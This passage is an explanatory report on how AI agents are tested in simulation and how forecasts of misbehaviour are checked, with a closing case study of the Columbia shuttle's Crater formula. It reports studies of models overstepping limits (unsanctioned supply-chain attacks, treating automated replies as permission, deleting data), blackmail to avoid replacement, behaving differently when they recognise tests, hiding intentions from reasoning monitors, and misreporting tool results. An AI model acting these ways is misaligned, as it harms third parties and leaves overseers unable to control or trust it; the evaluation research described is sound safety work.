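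One likely cause is that developers train language models to be helpful assistants, whereas real users often give incomplete instructions and add details later. For *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues trained a model on the human side of real conversations. GPT-4o solved 57.4% of maths and coding problems when this model played the user, and 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o did. The comparison doesn't establish which figure is closer to the rate with real users, but the 17-point difference is larger than many of the improvements developers report between models.

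### A simulated attack outside the task

AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack third-party open-source software projects while working on a difficult cybersecurity challenge. Tampering with such a project is called a supply-chain attack because the harm spreads to everyone who uses the software. Researchers who simulate customers can check their results with people, but AISI had no equivalent way to check its results.

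AISI based its test for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks on earlier incidents in which models had taken similar actions against real projects. According to its report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), every action in the test took place in a simulated environment. OpenAI's classifiers, designed to block such activity, were off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. The GPT-5.5 figure came from a smaller set of tests, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, so it is weaker evidence that the model would never complete an attack.

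GPT-6 Astra acted against outside targets less often when AISI stated the limits of the task more explicitly, but it still did so in 4 of 49 runs from a subset of the scenarios. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The model had often considered the task's limits in its written reasoning before going beyond them, so misunderstanding alone does not explain the behaviour.

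The simulated replies may also have affected the model's behaviour. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that the model sometimes treated this message as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have refused, but people do leave agents to work unattended, and an automated reply is realistic in those cases.

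OpenAI's own tests led to a more favourable conclusion. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent. Both results can be correct, because most coding tasks probably offer little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI chose situations in which an attack might be tempting. The 29.2% is therefore a rate for those situations without the usual safeguards, and estimating a rate for ordinary use would require knowing how often such situations arise. It is still strong evidence that the model can choose to carry out a complete attack that nobody asked for.

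### Models learned from an agent's records

All these tests run the real agent. Researchers have also replaced the agent with a component model learned from its recorded runs. The usual choice is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state. The queue with constant rates is an example. For an agent, the states might be "reading a file", "waiting for permission" and "deleting data". If 2 of 1,000 recorded steps from the reading state led to deleting, the learned probability of that move is 0.002.

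A program can use the chain to simulate millions of runs without calling the language model. It can also calculate the exact probability of reaching an unsafe state, using equations like those for h(k) in the queue. This calculation is called probabilistic model checking.

*Pro2Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, then follows a new run and intervenes when the calculated risk of an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. With a low threshold, it intervened early in up to 93.6% of unsafe tasks for household agents. In driving tests, it predicted all the traffic violations and collisions, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) proposes updating a related model continuously while the agent works.

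These results support using learned chains for warnings in tasks similar to the recorded ones. A low threshold also interrupts some harmless runs, so catching most failures does not show that the calculated probabilities are accurate. To check the probabilities, researchers would have to predict how often an agent fails in new runs and then count the failures.

A chain can reproduce the records well and still predict badly when conditions change. Suppose an agent's commands fail at random 10% of the time. After one or two failures in a row the agent tries again, but after three it deletes the whole folder and starts over. About 1% of recorded failures are the third in a row, so a chain with a single state for "command failed" gives the agent a 1% chance of deleting the folder after any failure, which is correct on average. During an outage, when every command fails, the chain predicts about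 a 3% chance of deletion within three commands, whereas the real agent is certain to delete the folder.

The modeller could prevent this error by using separate states for one, two and three failures in a row, but would first have to suspect that the number of failures mattered. Keeping the whole recent history is rarely practical. With 20 possible actions, there are 8,000 sequences of three, and most would seldom or never appear in the records.

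A state that never appears is a worse problem, because the chain then has no probabilities for what happens next. Software can fill the gap with equal probabilities or with those of a similar state, but these are guesses about the agent. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 runs by hand, 30 for each model on each task. By the 3/n rule, a behaviour absent from 30 runs could still occur in up to 10% of runs. The full collection has about 240 runs for each model and task, which lowers the limit to about 1.3%, but only for the same kinds of task.

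The main reason to run the real language model when testing an agent's behaviour is that a tester can put it in an unfamiliar state and observe how it responds. A learned chain is more useful for repeating familiar situations with little compute, or for deciding which states to test next.

### Recognising the test

Unlike a Markov chain, a running agent may notice that its surroundings are artificial. Most systems in a simulation respond only to the inputs that the tester meant to vary, but an agent also reads incidental details such as implausible names, empty mailboxes and mismatched dates. If it behaves differently once it recognises a test, the simulation produces wrong results even when every tool works exactly like the real one. This evaluation awareness is a failure of fidelity that depends on both what the agent can notice and how the simulation works.

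Conventional software can also behave differently during tests if somebody designs it to. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Language models can behave this way without anyone having intended it.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to be a test. The score was the probability that a model gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both models and people did better on agents'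 transcripts than on ordinary chats.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked directly, not how often it raises the question unprompted. More recent evidence suggests that agents can work out a great deal about their situation. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, despite measures to prevent this. OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

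Testers usually count the signs that a model recognises a test in its written reasoning, but this record is becoming less dependable. Financial Express reports an OpenAI test of whether models could alter their reasoning when instructed to. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra did so in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. A model that can do this might recognise a test without writing it down, so a low count does not show that the model was rarely aware of being tested.

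### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognizing a simulation matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 control of an invented company's email. The model learned that an employee planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the employee in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that it was, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

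If the belief caused the whole difference, a model that recognised four tests in five would commit blackmail in 0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1% = 16% of test runs. It would do so in 55% of real situations that it recognised as real.

However, the belief may not have caused the whole difference. The researchers did not control whether the model concluded in a given run that the situation was real, and a model already inclined to blackmail might have been more likely to call it real. To separate cause from effect, researchers have to change the belief themselves.

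*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to add type hints, which are harmless code annotations, only when it believed it was being tested. The researchers then altered the model's internal activations along a direction associated with recognising tests. The model wrote fewer type hints, as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. This is good evidence that a belief about testing can control behaviour and that testers can suppress that belief. But the researchers had trained the behaviour deliberately, and a belief that arose by itself may be harder to suppress.

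Anthropic tried a similar intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. When its researchers suppressed internal features associated with recognising artificial situations, harmful behaviour increased in some tests. The model had not been trained for the experiment, so this result is more relevant to ordinary safety tests. However, changing activations can affect more than one belief, which weakens the result.

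An agent that recognises a simulation may act more carefully because it suspects its conduct is being tested, or attack targets more freely because it believes they are imaginary. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its supply-chain test. It is unclear which effect is stronger, so 29.2% may be too high or too low for comparable real situations. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is also uncertain, because the two models may not recognise simulations equally often.

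### More realistic tests

Many testers reply that they can reduce the problem by making simulations harder to recognise. The best evidence for this comes from the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), in which AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. AISI extended Petri to imitate a coding agent in use inside an AI company. None of the models tested could reliably tell transcripts of the simulation from transcripts of real use.

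That check corresponds to validating a component model, and testers could routinely include it in such studies. Its result applies only to the models and tasks involved. A newer model might detect flaws that the tested ones missed, and coding tasks are relatively easy to imitate because testers have many real examples. Nobody has a comparable collection of real situations in which an agent could start a cyberattack or seize control of a company's computers. Even a convincing imitation of one may look suspicious because it is so unusual.

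A sandbox is also harder to make realistic when it is isolated. Real agents often have internet access, so its absence is a clue that the agent is in a simulation. Connecting the sandbox to the internet would remove that clue but could let the agent harm real people. An agent can also mistake real people for part of a simulation. In another AISI test, reported in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, an agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real but apparently treated the developers it found there as part of the exercise.

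## Forecasts of AI misbehaviour checked after release

The developer of a popular chatbot can draw realistic test situations from the millions of real conversations it already has. In a deployment simulation, the developer replays the openings of past conversations to a new model, counts how often the model misbehaves, and uses that rate to forecast misbehaviour after release. Once people have used the model for a few weeks, the developer can count again and check the forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this method at OpenAI on four of the company's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

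### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model, X, writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer is not yet tracking.
4. The developer fixes the instructions for its graders, which are language models that each check answers for one kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers they flag is the forecast.
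5. After release, the same graders check real conversations with X.

Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a simulation in which model X answers openings from model Y's conversations. In 5.4 → 5.2, for example, GPT-5.4 answers messages sent to GPT-5.2. The method resembles Menner's trace-driven model, which feeds recorded service times directly into a simulation, but here the recordings supply the surroundings and the system under test is real. The simulation covers only one answer per conversation because nobody knows how the user would have replied to X. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

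The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, of which 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They included only conversations whose users had allowed it, and removed identifying information. They excluded business customers, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses. The graders tracked 20 behaviours, of which 11 were disallowed or harmful content, such as hate speech, and nine were misaligned actions, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not.

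### Predicting whether a behaviour will increase

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so the three changes of model give 27 comparisons. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them, and the simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of these (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of changes this large.

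Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10.

A developer also doesn't know before release which rates will change by 1.5 times. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts were right in 16. The cases where the simulation itself predicted a large change are perhaps more useful to look at. By the published rates, it predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in 10 of those. One of the two errors was on help with violent wrongdoing, where the simulation predicted that the rate would fall by more than half from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but it rose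 by about a quarter.

### Predicting the rate

The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as incidents per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
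| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted this would become six times rarer, but it became three times more common.

Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a correlation of 0.87 and a median error of 1.5, calculated from the published rates. For the same 20 behaviours, the simulation had a correlation of 0.88 and the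 same median error.

The team had registered a stricter comparison in advance. If the graders flag K of N answers and the forecast was p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. It measures how improbable the forecast made the observed count. Multiplied by 100,000 for readability, the simulation's score was 57 points worse than the no-change assumption for calculator hacking, 100 points worse for fabricated facts and 97 points better for tool results. The other 17 behaviours together added only 5 points to the difference, so three behaviours largely decided the comparison.

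Overall, the simulation scored slightly worse than assuming no change. To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the team recalculated the result for every possible combination of signs of the differences for individual behaviours. The simulation did at least as well as in the real result in 66% of the combinations (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that it beat the no-change assumption. It had the smaller error factor for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. But selecting behaviours that changed a lot favours the simulation, because the no-change assumption is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for each of them.

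The simulation did better when compared with forecasts based on the difficult prompts. To turn those test results into rates, the team fitted a line for each behaviour through the results of just three earlier models, which is very few. The line for non-violent wrongdoing predicted 0.7 incidents per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. OpenAI built these prompts to stress models rather than to forecast rates, so they are a fairly weak baseline.

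The history of the forecasts also affects how strong they are as evidence. The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. It then found two errors. One made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. The other gave the GPT-5.2 rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse.

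| Version | p-value against no change | p-value against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March forecasts | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. A developer deciding whether to release a model has only a forecast like the one the team made in March, which did not clearly beat either alternative. The April forecasts are better evidence of what the improved simulation can do, but the next model would be a fairer test of it.

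### Errors from the simulation and from changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running an extra simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered openings from its own conversations. The ratio of the forecast to the real rate is then a product of two ratios:

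forecast / real = (5.4 → 5.2 / 5.4 → 5.4) × (5.4 → 5.4 / real).

The first ratio compares simulated answers to the old and new openings, so it measures the effect of changed traffic. The second compares simulated and real answers to the same kind of traffic, so it measures the error of the simulated environment. The two errors can partly cancel, so a fairly accurate forecast can result from two larger errors. Suppose the graders flag 30 simulated answers per 100,000 with the old openings and 20 with the new ones, and the real rate is 40. The old traffic raises the forecast by a factor of 1.5 and the simulated environment halves it, so the forecast of 30 is only 25% too low.

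For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects this happened mainly because it generated the simulated answers with different software from that used to serve users, and says it has since corrected this. A developer can measure the error caused by the environment before a release by replaying the current model's conversations to that same model.

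The effect of changed traffic is harder to measure in advance. The small effect found here comes from successive models that people used in similar ways, and Williams and colleagues warn that it is weak evidence about a model with new abilities or tools. For a typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week within a single model's period of use than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions complicate this comparison. The team had drawn openings from the whole period, and now thinks the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

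### Mistakes by the graders

The same graders produce both the forecast and the figure it is checked against, so their mistakes can go unnoticed. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, which adds about 100 incidents per 100,000 to both counts. If the true rate doubles from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the measured rate rises only from 110 to about 120. A forecast of 110 would then be only about 8% too low, even though it missed the doubling.

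OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports, but they are less reliable for some behaviours than for others. In later reports, OpenAI describes the grader for fabricated facts as less precise and suggests that removing personal details from conversations may cause false alarms. Fabricated facts had the largest effect on the comparison with the no-change assumption, so the p-value of 0.66 is uncertain.

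For misaligned actions, the graders also read the model's written reasoning, because they need to know what the model had concluded before it answered to tell a lie from an honest mistake. If future models reveal less in their reasoning, the graders could miss more lies both before and after release, and the forecasts could still look accurate.

### New and rare misbehaviour

The audit in step 3 is meant to find behaviours that nobody thought to track. Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new behaviour that the team knew of in this period. The team reports that an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, which the team already knew about when they ran the audit.

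An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 answers found no new behaviours. The team assumed the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average and have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. If the team's assumption is right, the audit rules out new behaviours above roughly that rate, but one past success is not enough to establish the assumption.

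Simulations are likely to miss very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has a 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, chance of containing it. By the 3/n rule, a 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling to estimate the rates of rarer behaviours. Importance sampling would not help with a failure that only a new tool makes possible, because no old conversation would lead to it.

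### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and the files and websites it used may have changed by the time of the replay. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 play the tools, much as GPT-4 does in ToolEmu, and replayed about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave this tool simulator four aids:

- the record of the original run, including any tool failures
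- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can execute many commands for real
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

Another copy of GPT-5.4 judged how realistic the simulations were. It saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to say which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

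How convincing a simulated run looks can depend on the judge. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), where the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was both the agent and the judge, it found the simulated run more convincing only 42% of the time. The record of the original run also helps less when the new model approaches a task differently, and that different approach may be what causes new misbehaviour.

A stronger check compares the simulation's rates of misbehaviour with the real ones. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own past tasks with simulated tools, the two were close, roughly within the margins of error. This supports using the simulation for models that work in similar ways.

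### Whether models recognise the replay

A replayed conversation contains a real person's words, so it gives a model few reasons to suspect a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as tests or real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests. The traditional tests were often recognisable from exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution". The real conversations that it mislabelled mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

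The team also measured how often GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested, graded or monitored. It explicitly mentioned a possible alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in traditional alignment tests. It discussed possible grading or monitoring in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the test runs. On all these measures, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations.

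In the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one reply suggests that tool errors make models suspect they are being tested, in both real and simulated use. That might explain why suspicion was slightly lower in simulation. If so, the lower figure partly reflects a flaw in the simulation, which left out errors that the model would meet in real use. The comparison is still the best evidence that replaying conversations reduces evaluation awareness, but it covers only one model, and newer models may notice more.

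### Public conversations and outside auditors

Outside auditors can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to older versions of ChatGPT and agreed to the release of their conversations. Forecasts based on 100,000 conversation openings from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

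*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's answers to WildChat messages at about the same rate as in real use, although the messages were at least a year older than the model. But the forecast errors varied widely, with 95% of forecasts within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For six behaviours connected with agents and tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting, so these conversations are a poor substitute for long tasks.

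Auditors usually can't see a model's reasoning. Without it, the average forecast error for misaligned actions rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An auditor could therefore use public conversations to detect large differences in ordinary chat behaviour, but could hardly use them to certify that agents rarely misbehave.

Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 judge answers by 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat messages. For the 11 models that also had published Petri results, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.97. This agreement is surprising because Petri tests for serious misconduct in invented scenarios, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests. They suggest that both methods may partly measure a model's general quality, and acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models.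 Using another OpenAI model as the judge gave nearly the same ranking, but that model could share the preference.

No independent team appears to have repeated the central test, which compares forecasts of misbehaviour with the rates observed after release. The closest outside example is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulation. Its engineers can run 100 conversations in under ten minutes, and they have found failed tool calls and a faulty configuration this way. They replace any tool that could change an account with invented replies, so the simulation does not test how the bank's own systems behave. Nubank uses the simulation to choose versions for a live trial, then uses the trial to decide about release. Choosing versions for a trial requires much less accuracy than forecasting a rate.

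### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has included similar forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. Three months later, the GPT-5.6 card reported that nobody could fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because the simulation had changed too much.

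In April, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.5. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it did not list harassment among the significant differences between the two models. Most of the drop therefore probably came from changes in how OpenAI simulates and grades answers. To make its forecasts checkable, a developer would have to keep the old simulation and graders running until the new model had been in use for a few weeks.

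The GPT-5.6 card improves on the earlier one by comparing simulations of the new and old models, so a bias that affects both equally cancels out. It also reports the median error of the simulated environment, which was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned actions. The card predicts 40% more disallowed sexual content than with GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer harmful answers about mental health. OpenAI counted a difference as significant if it had less than a 10% probability of arising by chance, and did not adjust for the number of behaviours tested. About one unchanged behaviour in ten would pass that test, so some of the predicted changes may not be real.

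In one later forecast that was checked, the simulation of OpenAI's internal coding work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When employees began using the model, OpenAI's monitoring found increases of a similar size. Some of the replayed tasks came from employees' use of an early version of the same model, which made this forecast easier than one based only on its predecessor. The result is still useful evidence that the method can give advance warning of worse behaviour in agents.

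The forecast for the next model was more favourable but is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.6 Sol on matched coding tasks. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, which the graders rely on, so some of the reduction could come from misbehaviour that they no longer recognise. According to the news site Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo did not consider the model's low rates of misbehaviour in one set of tests substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model showed more evaluation awareness. Replaying real work should reduce the problem of evaluation awareness, but it can't make up for reasoning that no longer reveals what the model intends. OpenAI could find out how much of the reduction is real by grading the same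 runs on the model's actions alone, since deleted data leaves a trace whether or not the model wrote about it.

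## Accident reports: models used outside their data, and tests that reached real systems

Accident investigators start from a failure and work back to the assumptions that allowed it. Their reports show how people use simulations when time is short and the result matters. Engineers working on the space shuttle Columbia relied on formulas far outside the range of the data behind them. In 2026, AI models attacked real companies during tests because their simulated environments were not sealed off from real systems.

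### Columbia and the Crater formula

Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the loss to a piece of insulating foam that came off the fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. To estimate the damage, Boeing's analysts used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deep debris will penetrate the tiles that protect the shuttle from heat:

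p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ_P^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S_T^(1/4) · ρ_T^(1/6)).

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ_P are the projectile's length, diameter and density. V is the part of the projectile's speed directed straight into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's hard coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments. Crater is a component model that summarises the results of tests on tiles and does not represent how a tile breaks.

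NASA normally used the Crater formula before launch to judge whether small debris, usually ice, was a threat. The board compared the limits of the formula and its tests with the first analysis of the Columbia strike.

| Quantity | Tested or permitted range | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6 |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
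| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |

The foam's shape, density and speed were within the range tested, but its volume was, by one estimate, 400 times the largest tested. A second estimate, 1,920 cubic inches, was 640 times the largest.

The calculation depended heavily on an extrapolated input, V*. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003), the slides that Boeing's analysts prepared during the flight, gives V* from tests as 542 feet per second for a projectile of 0.11 cubic inches and 208 for one of 3 cubic inches. For the Columbia foam, at 1,920 cubic inches, the analysts used 33. They probably got this number by extending the rough power law that the measured values follow, which gives 32 at that volume. In one of their calculations, doubling V* reduced the predicted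 depth from 3.4 to 2.5 inches.

Crater predicted penetration deeper than the tiles were thick, such as 4.7 inches at one location where the tiles were 2.6 to 2.8 inches thick. Taken literally, this meant that the foam had exposed the aluminium frame, which could then burn through during re-entry. The engineers discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile.

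The first reason assumes that Crater, which overpredicted damage in tests with small projectiles, would also overpredict it for a piece at least 400 times larger. Parker and colleagues' own slides suggest why it might not. Foam is soft and the tile's coating is hard, so small pieces often fail to break through where Crater predicts damage. Once foam gets through, it can damage the tile badly. At the same speed, a piece 400 times larger has 400 times the energy, so the coating might have offered little protection against it.

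A model discrepancy can also change direction as conditions become more extreme. The straight line fitted to the simple machine underestimates its output below effort 3 and overestimates it above, so someone who had tested the line only at low efforts would wrongly expect it to underestimate output at high efforts too.

The second reason was better because the tiles did have a stronger layer, but nobody had tested whether it would stop a piece of foam this large.

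The analysts knew they were extrapolating. In the title of one slide they wrote that the test data indicated conservatism, but in its last point they noted that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". On the final slide they still concluded that a safe return was indicated even with significant tile damage, provided that an unfinished heat analysis raised no problem.

### The wing's leading edge

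The fatal damage was to the front edge of the wing, where the foam broke a panel of reinforced carbon-carbon, a heat-resistant composite. Crater's prediction was for the tiles, so the accident does not show whether it was too high or too low.

The analysts used a similar formula for the panels, which engineers had checked in 1984 against a cylinder of ice 0.875 inches wide and 3.75 inches long. It predicted that the foam would go through a panel if it struck at more than 15 degrees. One of the 15 impact scenarios had the foam striking a panel, at 21 degrees. In Parker and colleagues' table, the predicted depth at 20 degrees is 0.28 inches, which is more than a panel's thickness of about 0.233 inches.

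The analysts reasoned that foam is softer and less dense than ice, and concluded that a 21-degree impact was not a problem. They had no tests of foam on these panels. Comparing only the materials is also misleading, because the test cylinder would have weighed about 0.07 pounds, whereas investigators later estimated that the foam weighed 1.67 pounds. Some engineers were uncomfortable with the extrapolation, but nobody analyzed the panels again. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the managers in charge of the flight never received a full account of the analysis's assumptions and uncertainty.

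A photograph of the wing in orbit might have made the extrapolation unnecessary. The board found that engineers or managers had requested pictures three times, but the shuttle's managers decided not to obtain any.

After the accident, investigators fired a block of foam at real panels. The first test, on panel 6, produced a 5.5-inch crack, which would probably not have let in enough hot air to cause serious damage. For the second, in July 2003, they used a panel 8 that had flown 26 missions on the shuttle Atlantis. The foam hit it at 777 feet per second and an angle of 25.1 degrees, which included an allowance for rotation, and made a hole about 16 by 17 inches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cautions that the test could not reproduce Columbia's damage exactly, but it is very strong evidence that foam could break a panel. The difference between the two tests also shows how hard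 it would have been to predict the damage from a few experiments on other panels.

The board found NASA's tools, including Crater, inadequate and recommended validated computer models based on physics. *Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing*, by Fasanella, Lyle and colleagues, describes such a model. It divides the panel and the foam into about 71,000 small elements and uses separately measured material properties to calculate how each element deforms and breaks. The simulated hole was close to the real one in size and shape. The team made this comparison after the test, and its earlier predictions had no rule for when the panel would break, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. But engineers can test the parts of this model separately, which they could not do with Crater's single formula.

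### Rules on the credibility of simulations

NASA issued its Standard for Models and Simulations in 2008, partly in response to the Columbia accident. The standard allows extrapolation but requires modellers to document a model's limits of operation, roughly its calibrated range, and to warn decision-makers explicitly when an analysis exceeds them. It also asks for credibility ratings in several areas, including validation and input data quality. These rules would have required the warning about the test database to accompany the conclusion that the shuttle could return safely.

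Rules for automated vehicles give the regulator a larger role. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 lets manufacturers use simulation as part of the evidence for approving a fully automated vehicle, but they must first show that the simulation is credible. The regulation lists five properties to assess: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. Manufacturers must document how they calibrated their models and show that the validation data cover the functions they want to simulate. If the virtual results do not match physical tests well enough, the authority can ask for more tests. United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving use the same five properties.

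Such rules make it easier to notice a case like Crater, in which most inputs were in range and one was far outside it. A regulator cannot use them to determine how large the error is outside the range, and they work only if the modeller knows which quantities matter.

### Evaluations with an open internet connection

Columbia's engineers had a faulty model of a component, while the testers in the 2026 AI cases had the real component but were wrong about its surroundings.

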